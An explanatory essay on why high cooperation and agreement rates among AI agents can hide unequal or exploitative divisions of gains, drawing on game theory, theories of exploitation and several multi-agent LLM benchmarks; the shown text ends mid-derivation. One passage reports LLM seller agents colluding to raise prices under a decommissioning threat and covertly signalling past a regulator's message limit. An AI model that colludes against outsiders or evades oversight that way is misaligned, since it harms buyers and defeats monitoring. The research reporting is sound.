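# High cooperation rates and exploitative outcomes among AI agents

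## Cooperation, surplus and exploitation

An AI agent is a program, today usually a large language model with access to tools, that takes actions towards a goal with little supervision. Agents increasingly deal with one another. For example, one may negotiate for a buyer and another for the seller, or several may share a resource and each decide how much to leave for the rest. Agents can cooperate or reach a deal almost every time while one of them takes nearly everything the dealing produced, because rates of cooperation and agreement don't measure how the gains are divided. Explaining such outcomes requires some vocabulary from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Judging whether they are exploitative also requires some moral philosophy, because exploitation is a moral charge that an unequal split does not prove.

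### Two simple games

The standard model of cooperation is the prisoner's dilemma, which two scientists at the Rand Corporation invented about 1950. In the original story, two prisoners each choose whether to inform on the other or keep silent, without knowing what the other will do. Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) gives a version with money, in which each player picks "cooperate" or "defect". If both cooperate, each gets $3. If both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the cooperator gets nothing.

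A player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does, $5 instead of $3 against a cooperator and $1 instead of $0 against a defector. But if both defect, they get $1 each, when they could have had $3 each by cooperating. Games in which self-interest and joint interest conflict like this are called social dilemmas. Axelrod gives the example of two countries that would both gain if both dropped their trade barriers, although each does better by keeping its own. Cooperation is more likely when the same players meet repeatedly with no known last round, because defecting now can reduce a player's later earnings.

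An agent's *cooperation rate* is the share of its moves in a social dilemma that are cooperative. The *pooled cooperation rate* is the average of these rates across all agents in a pair or group. In a round where one player cooperates and the other defects, their rates are 100% and 0%, their payoffs are 0 and 5, and the pooled rate is 50%.

The second game is a price negotiation. For example, a seller will accept no less than 60 for an item, and a buyer will pay no more than 100. These limits are their *reservation prices*. If they don't reach a deal, the seller keeps the item and the buyer keeps the money. This outcome is the *disagreement point*. Any price between 60 and 100 leaves both better off than no deal. The *agreement rate* is the share of negotiations that end in a deal.

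The *surplus* is the total gain from trading, measured from the disagreement point. At a price p, the seller gains p − 60 and the buyer gains 100 − p, so the surplus is 40 at any price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001, revised 2022) gives an example with the same structure, in which a seller would accept as little as $50 for a television, a buyer would pay up to $100, and each gains $25 at a price of $75. A party's *surplus share* is the fraction of the realised surplus that it receives, which is (100 − p)/40 for the buyer here. *Efficiency* is the fraction of the largest possible surplus that the parties realise.

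| Outcome | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Buyer's surplus share | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 80 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 100% |
| Price of 98 | 2 | 38 | 5% | 100% |
| Price of 105 | −5 | 45 | −12.5% | 100% |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0% |

Deals at 80 and 98 are both fully efficient, so an evaluator who recorded only agreement and efficiency would score them the same. If a hundred such negotiations all closed at 98, the agreement rate would be 100%, but the buyers would get only 200 of the 4,000 units gained. A deal at 105 is a *loss-making deal*, one that leaves a party worse off than no deal. It still counts toward the agreement rate, and it is still fully efficient because the item goes to the party who values it more.

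An even division can also be inefficient. In an example from the encyclopedia entry, two parties split 100 units equally, and each irrationally burns 10 of its 50. Efficiency falls to 80%, but the outcome doesn't seem unfair, since each party still has half of what remains.

The same quantities apply to the prisoner's dilemma if mutual defection serves as the disagreement point. Mutual cooperation then yields a surplus of 4, split evenly. When only one player defects, the defector gains 4, the cooperator loses 1, and efficiency falls to 75%. With these payoffs, a single lopsided round lowers both the pair's efficiency and its cooperation count. Haggling over a price between 60 and 100 changes neither, since every price in that range is equally efficient.

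### Exploitation when both sides gain

To exploit someone, in the moral sense, is to take unfair advantage of them. Slavery and fraud are easy cases because the victim ends up worse off. Philosophers have focused more on cases in which the victim gains and agrees. The leading account of these cases is Alan Wertheimer's, whose book *Exploitation* appeared in 1996. Wertheimer and Matt Zwolinski give an example in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation*. After an unexpected blizzard, a hardware store raises the price of a snow shovel from $15 to $30. A customer for whom a shovel is now worth more than $30 buys one. The store has not threatened or deceived anyone, and both parties are better off than without the sale. If this is exploitation, it is because the customer pays too much.

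Taking too much of the surplus can't simply mean taking the larger share. That test seems to fit an employer who pays $3 for an hour of labour worth $10 to him, when the worker needs $2 to subsist and has nowhere else to go. The surplus is $8, and the employer keeps $7. But the test fails on the literature's standard example, a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the hiker values staying alive at $1 million and the water costs the seller almost nothing. The surplus is then about $1 million and the hiker gets 99.9% of it, so by this test the hiker is exploiting the seller.

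Wertheimer and Zwolinski think the exploited party commonly gains more than the exploiter. A surgeon who overcharges for a life-saving operation still gains less from it than the patient does. Someone who stands to gain little can easily walk away, which gives them bargaining power. This makes it hard to infer exploitation from surplus shares alone, because the weaker party may have the larger share.

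Wertheimer's own standard is the price the item would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market, where both parties are well informed and neither can take advantage of the other's special vulnerability. John Locke similarly thought that a merchant might fairly charge more for corn in a port near famine, since that was the market price there, but not charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for a £100 anchor. In the negotiation above, this standard distinguishes between deals that give the buyer the same share of the surplus. If similar items sell for 97, a price of 98 is close to fair, and the buyer gets only 5% of the surplus because this buyer does not value the item much above the market price. If they sell for 70, the seller has charged 28 too much.

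The standard has its own problems. Information takes effort or money to acquire, and people may legitimately profit from having it, so not every gap in knowledge makes a price unfair. Not every pressure does either. Someone who forgot to bring lunch will pay more for a sandwich, and that isn't unfair. *'Relief of oppression'*, a paper on what medical researchers owe to participants in poor countries, quotes Wertheimer's concession that the right baseline is "notoriously difficult to specify".

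Uneven rewards alone do not make an arrangement exploitative either. Hospital volunteers work without pay, but it would be strange to say the hospital exploits them for that reason alone. Wertheimer and Zwolinski conclude that there must also be a defect in how the terms were reached, though it need not be coercion or fraud. Desperation is not enough either, since a patient who has no real choice but to accept life-saving surgery is not exploited if the fee is reasonable.

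### Can a deal that helps both wrong anyone?

The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought that in mutually beneficial exploitation the exploited party suffers no wrongful loss and "can himself have no grievance". Later writers developed this idea into the *non-worseness claim*, which holds that if A has a right not to deal with B, and a deal between them is voluntary, benefits both and harms no third party, then making the deal cannot be morally worse than not making it. For example, someone who drives into a disaster area and sells generators at inflated prices has done more for the victims than the many people who stayed at home, whom nobody blames. In *Price Gouging, Non-Worseness, and Distributive Justice*, Zwolinski (2009) uses the claim to argue that price gouging is morally permissible, but allows that it does not show the gouger to be virtuous.

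The reply to Feinberg in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy depends on which alternatives were available. If two patients need blood and the only blood available is compatible with just the first, giving it to the first wrongs nobody, because no feasible alternative would have helped the second. In the shovel sale, by contrast, the store could have sold at $30, sold at $15 or not sold at all. The customer is better off at $30 than with no sale but worse off than at $15, so the loss falls on the customer. Likewise, the buyer who pays 98 is 2 better off than with no deal and 18 worse off than at a price of 80.

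This seems right as a reply to Feinberg, since the customer does have a grievance. It is less decisive against the non-worseness claim. A defender of that claim can accept that $15 would have been better for the customer and still ask why a seller who was free to stay at home owes anyone that price. Most theorists of exploitation still doubt the claim. Even those who accept it can draw different conclusions from it, since it is equally consistent with the view that staying at home is more blameworthy than people suppose.

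Whether to forbid such deals is a separate question. A ban may leave the weaker party with nothing, but if there is only one seller, it may also induce that seller to offer reasonable terms. *Exploitation in International Paid Surrogacy Arrangements* treats exploitativeness as a moral reason against an act, but one that other reasons can override, so a deal can be exploitative and still acceptable, all things considered. The comparison with other feasible deals is the part of this dispute that helps in judging outcomes, and an evaluator can make it without settling whom to blame.

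### Domination and unjust backgrounds

Wertheimer locates the wrong of exploitation in the terms of a transaction, while the economist John Roemer locates it in who owned what before anyone began to trade. On Roemer's account, group A exploits group B if B would be better off and A would be worse off if B withdrew from society with an equal share of society's transferable property. A must also be worse off if B withdraws with only what it already owns, which rules out cases where A does not depend on B. Wertheimer treats the background distribution as a separate question: "Justice relates to background situations, whereas exploitation relates to transactions."

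*Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination* (Vrousalis, 2013) rejects both views and defines exploitation as domination for self-enrichment. A exploits B when, within a systematic relationship, A uses B's vulnerability to extract a net benefit from B. B is vulnerable in the relevant sense when B lacks something needed to flourish and can get it only from A, who is free to withhold it. In the paper's test case, a passer-by could easily pull out a person stuck in a pit, and offers to do so for a million euros or a signature on a sweatshop contract. Vrousalis adds that the person in the pit may have started from a just position and turned down cheap insurance against this accident. There is then no background injustice of the kind Roemer's account relies on, yet the offer looks just as exploitative.

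The main objection to the domination view comes from Richard Arneson. Someone who sells a sandwich to a hungry customer profits from a need, but seems to do nothing wrong if the price is fair. On this argument, unfairness is what makes a transaction exploitative. Vrousalis (2016) replies that Arneson's fairness-based view misses genuine cases of exploitation and gives the concept no content beyond unfairness. The sandwich case does seem to show that using a need for gain is too broad a test on its own. The pit case still counts against Roemer, though defenders of the background view can answer, among other things, that justice already requires the passer-by to help.

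To judge whether the sale at 98 is exploitative, an investigator needs different facts under each account. Under Wertheimer's, the investigator needs the competitive price. Under Vrousalis's, the relevant facts are the buyer's need, the buyer's other options and the seller's use of both, and under Roemer's, they are how each side came to own what it has. The 95–5 division does not settle the question under any of the three.

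They also disagree about whether exploitation depends on the exploiter's state of mind, which matters when the parties are programs. Vrousalis allows for unintended exploitation, as when a buyer mistakes a destitute man for an eccentric millionaire and gets his coat for almost nothing. Benjamin Ferguson, another philosopher in the debate, requires that the exploiter believe, or be negligent in not believing, that the gain wrongs the other party. Applying that condition to software requires deciding what a program believes. We can call an *outcome* exploitative, meaning that one party takes unfair advantage of another even if both gain, without settling that question.

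### Unequal, unfair and exploitative

A split is unequal if the parties receive different amounts. Judging whether it is unfair also requires a *reference split*, the division that some stated principle recommends, to compare it with. An unfair split is exploitative only if one party got the unfair gain by taking advantage of the other.

An unequal split can be fair when one party has borne a cost that the bargaining figures omit. Suppose the seller in the 60/100 example has already spent 20 adapting the item to this buyer's needs. The seller's reservation price is still 60, because that money is lost whether or not there is a deal. At a price of 90, the seller takes 30 of the surplus of 40, a share of 75%. After subtracting the 20 already spent, each side gains 10. Greater need can also justify inequality. Welfare states transfer the product of able-bodied people's work to the sick and disabled,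 who do not give an equal amount of work in return, and, as Vrousalis remarks, no one wants to call the recipients exploiters.

An equal split can be unfair. In another case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a traveller whose hotel room has been burgled must sell a phone immediately to raise cash. With more time, it might sell for $1,000. The only available buyer will pay up to $200, and the traveller is desperate enough to accept $100. A price of $150 splits the surplus equally, but that surplus is measured from a disagreement point set by the burglary, so the price reflects that injustice.

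A transaction can also be unfair without being exploitative. Ferguson argues that, on the best accounts of fair exchange, most ordinary transactions are probably a little unfair to somebody, and usually neither party could tell which of them had gained too much. If the buyer and the seller both believed in good faith that the going rate was 98 when it was really 70, the price was unfair to the buyer. On Ferguson's account, the seller exploited the buyer only if the seller's ignorance was negligent.

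## What cooperation scores count and how much inequality they can hide

Researchers who test AI agents in social dilemmas usually report one of a few scores. The simplest is the cooperation rate. Another is the *normalised joint payoff*, which is the players' total payoff, rescaled typically so that 0 is the result when everyone defects and 1 is the result when everyone cooperates. In games about a shared resource, such as a fishery, the usual score is how long the resource lasts. These scores describe the group as a whole, so they don't directly show how much each player got. But a group score can still limit how unequal the individual payoffs could be, and in some games the limit is tight.

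### The limit in the prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists label the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma T (for a lone defector), R (for mutual cooperation), P (for mutual defection) and S (for a lone cooperator). In Axelrod's version they are 5, 3, 1 and 0. The game is symmetric, meaning both players face the same payoffs.

Suppose A and B play many rounds. Whenever they make the same move they get the same payoff, so any gap between them must come from rounds in which only one of them cooperates. Each round in which only A cooperates puts B ahead by T − S, and each round in which only B cooperates puts A ahead by the same amount. If a is the fraction of rounds in which only A cooperates, and b the fraction in which only B does, then on average per round:

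B's payoff − A's payoff = (T − S) × (a − b)

Akin (2012), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proves this equation. It is more useful here when restated in terms of cooperation rates. A's cooperation rate is a plus the fraction of rounds in which both cooperate, and B's is b plus that same fraction. So a − b is simply the difference between their rates:

payoff gap = (T − S) × (difference in cooperation rates)

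The player who cooperates less gets the higher payoff, whatever strategies the two players use. Anyone who knows both cooperation rates can therefore work out the payoff gap without seeing the payoffs themselves.

The pooled rate, c, is the average of the two players' cooperation rates, and it only limits how large the payoff gap can be. If c is at least one half, the two rates are furthest apart when one player always cooperates and the other cooperates at a rate of 2c − 1. The rates then differ by 2(1 − c), so the payoff gap can be at most 2(T − S)(1 − c).

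For example, suppose A always cooperates and B does so 80% of the time. The pooled rate is 90%. A gets 3 in four rounds out of five and nothing in the fifth, an average of 2.4. B gets 3 in those four rounds and 5 in the fifth, an average of 3.4. The gap of 1 is the largest that a pooled rate of 90% allows. Mutual defection would have given each of them 1, so A has gained 1.4 and B 2.4, which is 37% and 63% of the total gain. If both had cooperated 90% of the time, the pooled rate would have been the same, but there would have been no gap.

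The table keeps A cooperating in every round and varies B's rate.

| B's cooperation rate | Pooled rate | A's payoff | B's payoff | A's surplus share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 99% | 2.94 | 3.04 | 49% |
| 90% | 95% | 2.70 | 3.20 | 44% |
| 80% | 90% | 2.40 | 3.40 | 37% |
| 50% | 75% | 1.50 | 4.00 | 14% |
| 33% | 67% | 1.00 | 4.33 | 0% |

In this game, when the pooled rate is near 100%, almost every round is one of mutual cooperation, so both payoffs are close to 3 and the split is nearly equal. Much more inequality is possible as the rate falls. At 75%, which might look fairly good, one player may get only a seventh of the surplus, and at 67% that player may get none. Some strategies are designed to produce gaps like these.

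*The collapse of cooperation in evolving games* (2014) gives a related bound based on the share of rounds in which the two players' moves differ. The gap between their average payoffs is at most T − S times that share, and it is that large only if the same player is the lone defector every time. Two agents that take turns exploiting each other lose some joint payoff but end up with equal payoffs.

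Benchmarks often average over many pairs as well, which allows more inequality within any single pair for a given cooperation rate. Suppose eight pairs out of ten cooperate in every round, and in the other two, one player always cooperates while the other always defects. The pooled cooperation rate is again 90%, and the average gap is again 1. But all of the inequality is in two pairs, where the cooperator gets nothing and the defector gets 5 a round.

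### Dilemmas in which full cooperation pays unequally

The limit also depends on the players facing the same payoffs. Suppose instead that A gets 8 and B gets 2 when both cooperate, and each gets 1 when both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 1 more than it would from mutual cooperation (9 for A, 3 for B), so this is still a social dilemma.

If both agents cooperate in every round, the cooperation rate is 100% and the joint payoff is 10, the highest possible. Compared with mutual defection, A gains 7 and B gains 1, so A gets 87.5% of the surplus and B gets 12.5%. More cooperation can't make the split more equal, because the rate is already at its maximum. The split isn't necessarily exploitative, since A may bear burdens that the payoffs leave out, but someone who saw only the cooperation score would have no reason to check.

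### CoopEval and the joint payoff

Most benchmarks use games in which full cooperation gives every player the same payoff. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models from 2024 and 2025, and all four of its main games are of this kind. One is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In the public goods game, each of three players decides whether to put one unit into a common pool, which grows by half before all three share it equally. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the seller who named the lower price gets that price plus 2, and the other gets that same lower price minus 2. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a second player, who decides whether to share the returns.

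In the trust game, the joint payoff can hide an unequal split. If the investor entrusts the money and the second player shares, each gets 10. If the second player keeps everything, the investor gets 0 and the second player gets 20. The total is 20 either way, so the normalised joint payoff is a perfect 1 in both cases, although the investor in the second case would have been better off with mutual defection, which pays 4 each. The cooperation rate does distinguish the two cases, since it falls to 50% in the second. Averaging each model's payoffs over both roles would also hide the inequality, because a model that never shares would average 10 against a copy of itself, the same as one that always shares.

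Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points. With nothing added to the games, the newer models nearly always defected. The researchers then added four kinds of mechanism that could, in theory, make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players:

- *Repetition*: the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round after each one.
- *Reputation*: players change partners every round and see a record of each new partner's past moves. One version also includes the records of that partner's earlier partners.
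- *Mediation*: players can hand their decision to a mediator, whose published rules depend on who else has done so.
- *Contracts*: players can agree on payments to one another that depend on the moves they make.

The models proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use. The researchers rescaled the payoffs in each game so that 0 meant universal defection and 1 meant universal cooperation, then averaged them across the four games.

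| Mechanism | Average score | Lowest-scoring model | Highest-scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | −0.132 | 0.143 |
| Reputation, longer records | 0.227 | 0.089 | 0.315 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.321 | 0.200 | 0.399 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.496 | 0.650 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 0.243 | 0.868 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.450 | 1.138 |

Contracts produced the best average score and the widest spread between models. A score above 1 means a model earned more than it would have if everyone had always cooperated. No outcome in these games has a higher total payoff than full cooperation, so the excess must have come from other players.

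The spread is clearest in the public goods game. With contracts, the average payoff was 1.438, compared with 1 if nobody contributes and 1.5 if everybody does. Each contribution adds half a unit to the total, so this average corresponds to players contributing about 88% of the time. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.846, less than it would have received if nobody had contributed, while Qwen3-30B, the cheapest model in the test, averaged 1.776. With repetition, the average was much lower, at 1.166, but all six models averaged between 1.136 and 1.198.

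Side payments are the most likely explanation. A payment from one player to another leaves their joint payoff unchanged. Tewolde and colleagues note that some kinds of contract are known to lead to unequal outcomes, and that Claude "can sometimes be overly nice" under contracts. They also give an example in which the first player can earn 10 if the second makes a move that earns the second nothing. A payment of 5 makes that move worthwhile for the second player and leaves each with 5. But the second player's alternative is worth only 1, so a payment of 2 would also have been enough, leaving the first player with 8 and the second with 2.

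These figures are weak evidence about particular models. The researchers ran each combination of models only three times, and the uncertainty on Claude's 0.846 is ±0.624. A model's average over many groups also doesn't show its share within any one group. A low average may mean that others took advantage of the model, or that it played badly and everyone in its groups suffered. Bad play probably explains part of GPT-4o's score of 0.243 under mediation, since it often failed to delegate to the mediator even when delegating was in its interest. Separating the two explanations requires the payoffs from each match, which *CoopEval* gives only as colour-coded charts.

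The researchers also simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. Average scores then rose to between 0.99 and 1 under repetition, mediation and contracts. The models still common at the end must be earning about the same as one another, since any that earned less would have kept becoming rarer. This kind of equality comes from removing the models that did badly, so it is little evidence of how a fixed set of agents would divide their gains.

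### When the best score requires free-riders

In some games, the highest possible score requires an unequal outcome. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, developed a method for studying much larger groups than earlier tests had used. They asked three models to describe a strategy for a game in words and then write it as a program. Half the prompts asked for a "Collective" strategy, using words such as *altruistic* or *prosocial*, and half for a "Selfish" one. The researchers could then run the resulting 9,216 programs against each other in groups of up to 256 without querying the models again.

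Their main score, *welfare efficiency*, is the players' total reward over 20 rounds, rescaled so that 0 is the lowest total possible in the game and 1 the highest. One of their three games is a collective risk dilemma, in which the players avert a disaster if at least half of them contribute. Everyone then gets 2, and anyone who did not contribute keeps an extra 1. Contributions beyond the required half are wasted, so the total is highest when exactly half the players contribute.

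In a group of four, that means two players get 2 a round and the other two get 3. If all four contribute, everyone gets 2, and the score is about 0.71. Full cooperation with equal payoffs therefore scores well below an outcome in which half the group free-rides. The score is also the same whether the players take turns contributing or the same two always contribute. Over 20 rounds, turn-taking gives each player 50. If the same two always contribute, they get 40 each and the others get 60 each. Each player would get 20 if nobody contributed, so the two contributors together get a third of the surplus.

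In the experiments, groups did best in this game when roughly 40 to 50% of their programs were Collective. When the researchers tested the programs against every possible history of a short four-player game, the Collective programs contributed 70 to 91% of the time, depending on the model, and the Selfish ones 19 to 24%. The Collective programs therefore probably made most of the contributions in the best-scoring groups. Willis and colleagues don't report how the rewards were divided between the two types, but they point out that a program that defects in a mostly Collective group earns more without endangering the threshold.

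That difference in earnings affects whether cooperation lasts. The researchers simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude chosen by anyone whose agent earned more. In groups of 64, the Selfish programs took over, and welfare efficiency ended at 23% in the collective risk game, 15% in a game about a shared resource and 4% in a public goods game. In groups of four, efficiency was higher, at 57%, 91% and 65% respectively. An evaluator who looked only at the total for a half-Collective group would see a nearly ideal outcome and miss the difference in earnings that could undo it.

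### Shared resources and early measures of equality

Survival scores can hide even more inequality. Suppose five agents fish a lake that holds 100 tons, and whatever they leave each month doubles, up to that capacity. Together they can take 50 tons a month indefinitely. The lake survives equally well whether each agent takes 10 tons or one takes 42 and the others take 2 each. The total catch is also the same, so an efficiency score wouldn't distinguish the two cases either.

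In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), Perolat, Beattie and colleagues studied agents that learned by trial and error to collect apples, which regrew faster where more apples remained. They argued that no single number could describe such a group, so they reported efficiency, sustainability, peace and equality. In one experiment, only one of twelve agents could temporarily remove others from the game. It learned to keep them out of a territory, where it harvested sustainably and collected more than they did. Inequality was higher on maps where the layout made it easier for agents to shut each other out.

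The lake comes from GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built for language-model agents in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Each month, the agents fish and then discuss their catches. The paper adopts the idea of reporting several measures, including an equality score based on the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. A score of 100 means that every agent collected the same amount. The best model, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for the full 12 months in 53% of runs, with an equality score of 94.4. Claude 3 Haiku's agents scored 91.0 for equality, but they exhausted the resource in the first month of every run. Judged by equality alone, they would look almost as good as GPT-4o's.

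Piatti and colleagues also gave four GPT-4o agents three months to settle into a sustainable pattern, then added a newcomer instructed to care only about its own profit. The share of runs in which the resource survived fell from 53% to 33%, and equality fell from 94.4 to 71.7. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch at first, then cut back after the others talked to it.

Some later papers keep the equality measure and others don't. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) follows GovSim but uses survival time and efficiency as its two key measures. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, still measure inequality, but for much of their analysis they combine it with the other measures in a single score that gives most weight to survival and to avoiding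 overuse. A group can therefore offset a less equal division in its score by making the resource last longer. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) reports the level of cooperation, average resources and the Gini coefficient separately, so readers can see when one improves at the expense of another.

### Cooperation at outsiders' expense

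All these scores cover only the players in the dilemma. In the original story, the two prisoners cooperate by keeping silent, which doesn't help the victims of their crime. Sellers in a market face a similar dilemma. Each can win customers by undercutting the others, but all of them may earn more if they cooperate to keep prices high, which makes buyers pay more.

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, set up a market with five selling agents and five buying agents. Each lot of metal cost a seller 80 and was worth 100 to a buyer, so every trade produced a surplus of 20. In each of 30 rounds, sellers named asking prices and buyers made bids, and the market matched the lowest asks with the highest bids. The researchers took 90, the midpoint, as the competitive price. In some sessions the sellers could message one another. The researchers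 also added, separately and together, a warning that a regulator was watching for collusion and a message from the chief executive threatening to decommission sellers who did not keep their profit margins healthy.

| Condition | Average price | Buyer's share of the surplus per trade | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 87.71 | 61% | 613 |
| Messages | 90.52 | 47% | 451 |
| Messages and oversight | 86.24 | 69% | 365 |
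| Messages and pressure for profit | 96.26 | 19% | 378 |
| Messages, oversight and pressure | 96.16 | 19% | 450 |

Sellers who could exchange messages coordinated more, and their asking prices grew more alike over the session. The effect of messages on the price paid is less certain, because the uncertainty ranges for the first two conditions overlap. Pressure from the chief executive had a much clearer effect, leaving buyers with about a fifth of the surplus on each trade. Under that pressure, the regulator's warning made almost no difference. Without the pressure, oversight lowered prices. When oversight detected collusion, it limited the sellers' messages to five characters, but some sellers kept signalling, for example with a single downward arrow.

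The sellers' cooperation often didn't pay, even for them. With messages, they earned more per trade but less in total, because they sold less. Dividing total profit by the average margin suggests roughly 43 trades with messages and 79 without. On that rough estimate, the buyers' combined gains fell from about 980 to about 410. An evaluator who scored only the sellers' coordination would have counted the messages as an improvement. A joint payoff that included the buyers would have reflected the lost trades but not the change in price, which only moves money from buyers to sellers.

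## Why an agreement does not settle its terms

In the price negotiation between 60 and 100, the buyer and the seller both have a reason to agree, but their interests in the price are directly opposed. Bargaining theory, the part of game theory that deals with such situations, can explain why self-interested parties reach a deal, but that explanation is consistent with almost any division of the surplus. Some theories lead to a single division by adding assumptions about fairness or the procedure, but they don't all lead to the same one.

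### The demand game

In the early 1950s, the mathematician John Nash studied a simple form of bargaining that economists now call the Nash demand game. Each party writes down how much of the surplus it wants, without seeing the other's demand. If the demands add up to no more than the surplus, each party gets what it asked for. Otherwise, there is no deal and both get nothing.

In the price negotiation, the surplus is 40. If the seller demands 38, the buyer's best reply is to demand 2, because demanding 3 would end the deal and demanding 1 would get the buyer less. The seller's best reply to a demand of 2 is 38. Neither can do better by changing only its own demand, so the two demands form a *Nash equilibrium*. The same is true of 20 and 20, 5 and 35, and every other pair of demands that adds up to 40.

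In all these equilibria, the agreement rate and efficiency are 100%, while the buyer's share of the surplus can be anything from 0 to 100%. (There is also an equilibrium without a deal, in which both parties demand the whole 40 and neither can gain by changing only its own demand.) Which equilibrium the parties reach depends on what they expect. A buyer who is sure that the seller will demand 38 does best to settle for 2, which gives sellers a reason to keep demanding 38.

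### Repeated dealings

Repetition makes cooperation possible in the prisoner's dilemma, but it does not settle the terms of cooperation either. The *folk theorem* applies to games that the same players repeat indefinitely. If the players are patient enough, any average payoffs they could produce by some pattern of moves can arise in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than its *punishment level*. This is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player when it responds as well as it can.

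Economists measure patience with a *discount factor*, δ, a number between 0 and 1. A payoff in the next round is worth δ times the same payoff now. A risk that the game will end has the same effect, so an 80% chance of another round corresponds to a discount factor of 0.8.

In Axelrod's version of the prisoner's dilemma, the punishment level is 1, since a player can always get at least that by defecting. Two players, A and B, might follow a lopsided pattern in which A cooperates every round and B alternates between cooperating and defecting. If either departs from the pattern, both defect forever. As long as they follow it, A averages 1.5 a round and B averages 4, so A gets only a seventh of the surplus above the punishment level.

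A has the most to gain from breaking the pattern in a round when B cooperates. Defecting would bring A 5 at once instead of 3, but only 1 in every later round. Sticking to the pattern is at least as good for A if

3/(1 − δ²) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

The left side is the present value of getting 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, and the right side is the present value of getting 5 once and then 1 forever. The inequality holds when δ is at least about 0.84. B needs a discount factor of only about 0.37. Two rational, selfish players with discount factors of 0.9 can therefore keep this up indefinitely.

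Equal cooperation, enforced by the same threat, requires a discount factor of only 0.5. The lopsided pattern requires the player who gets less to be more patient than that. If both players are very patient, the pattern can be even more lopsided, with A getting just above 1 and B getting nearly 4.33. The threat of permanent defection, which textbooks use to explain why cooperation is rational, also makes it rational for A to accept these terms. The theorem shows only that self-interest alone doesn't rule out such patterns, not that they are likely.

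### Dividing by principle

One way to narrow the range is to ask what a reasonable division would look like and work out which divisions qualify. In 1950 Nash proposed four conditions, or axioms:

- *Efficiency*: no other feasible outcome is better for both parties.
- *Symmetry*: if the parties' positions are interchangeable, they get the same.
- *Scale invariance*: the units in which each party's payoffs are measured make no difference.
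- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: removing options that the parties would not have chosen makes no difference.

Nash proved that only one rule satisfies all four. It selects the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point:

(V₁ − d₁) × (V₂ − d₂)

Here V₁ and V₂ are the parties' payoffs from the deal, and d₁ and d₂ are their payoffs without one. In the price negotiation, the product is 2 × 38 = 76 at a price of 98 and reaches its maximum of 20 × 20 = 400 at a price of 80.

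The payoffs in the formula measure how much each party values an outcome, which need not be proportional to money. If the buyer fears losing the deal, so that the first few units of gain matter far more to it than later ones, the product is largest at a higher price. The more cautious party gets less, which is one reason not to treat the Nash solution as a definition of fairness.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky objected to the last of the four axioms and proposed a different rule in 1975. It uses each party's *ideal gain*, the most that party could get while the other is no worse off than with no deal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the efficient outcome at which both parties get the same fraction of their ideal gains. In the negotiation between 60 and 100, each party's ideal gain is 40, so both rules give a price of 80.

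The two rules give different prices if a regulation forbids prices below 80. The seller's ideal gain is still 40, but the buyer's falls to 20. The Nash solution stays at 80 because the regulation removed only prices it had not selected. At that price, the buyer gets all of its ideal gain and the seller gets half. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to 86.67, where the seller gains 26.67 and the buyer gains 13.33, so each gets two-thirds of its ideal gain.

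Both answers are reasonable. The buyer can ask why a ban on prices nobody was going to agree to should reduce its gain by a third. The seller can answer that a compromise should take account of what each side could have hoped for, and that the buyer now has less to hope for. Kalai and Smorodinsky argued that if the most one party can gain rises at every level of gain for the other, that party shouldn't end up with less. The Nash solution can violate this. Choosing between the two rules means choosing which axiom to give up, and an evaluator who uses either rule as a reference split has to defend that choice.

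### Dividing by procedure

Other theories try to predict the division from the rules of the negotiation. The best known is Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of alternating offers. In *ECO2030*, a lecture for economics students, Osborne (2018) builds up to this model from simpler games.

In the simplest of these games, player 1 proposes a division of a pie of size 1, and player 2 can only accept or refuse. Refusing brings player 2 nothing, so player 1 can claim the whole pie. If player 2 may make one counter-offer, and the pie is worth as much later as now, player 2 refuses anything less than the whole pie because it will make the last offer. If waiting makes the pie worth less, player 2 values the whole pie in the next period at only δ₂ (its discount factor), so player 1 offers exactly δ₂ and keeps 1 − δ₂. The players reach agreement in all three games (though possibly only in the second period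 if waiting doesn't reduce the pie's value), but the terms depend entirely on who makes the last offer and how much waiting reduces the pie's value.

Rubinstein's model has no last offer. The players take turns proposing until one of them accepts. Let x be player 1's share when player 1 proposes, and y be player 1's share when player 2 proposes. Each proposer offers just enough to make the other indifferent between accepting now and waiting to make its own proposal. This gives two equations:

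y = δ₁x

1 − x = δ₂(1 − y)

Substituting the first into the second gives the first proposer's share:

x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂)

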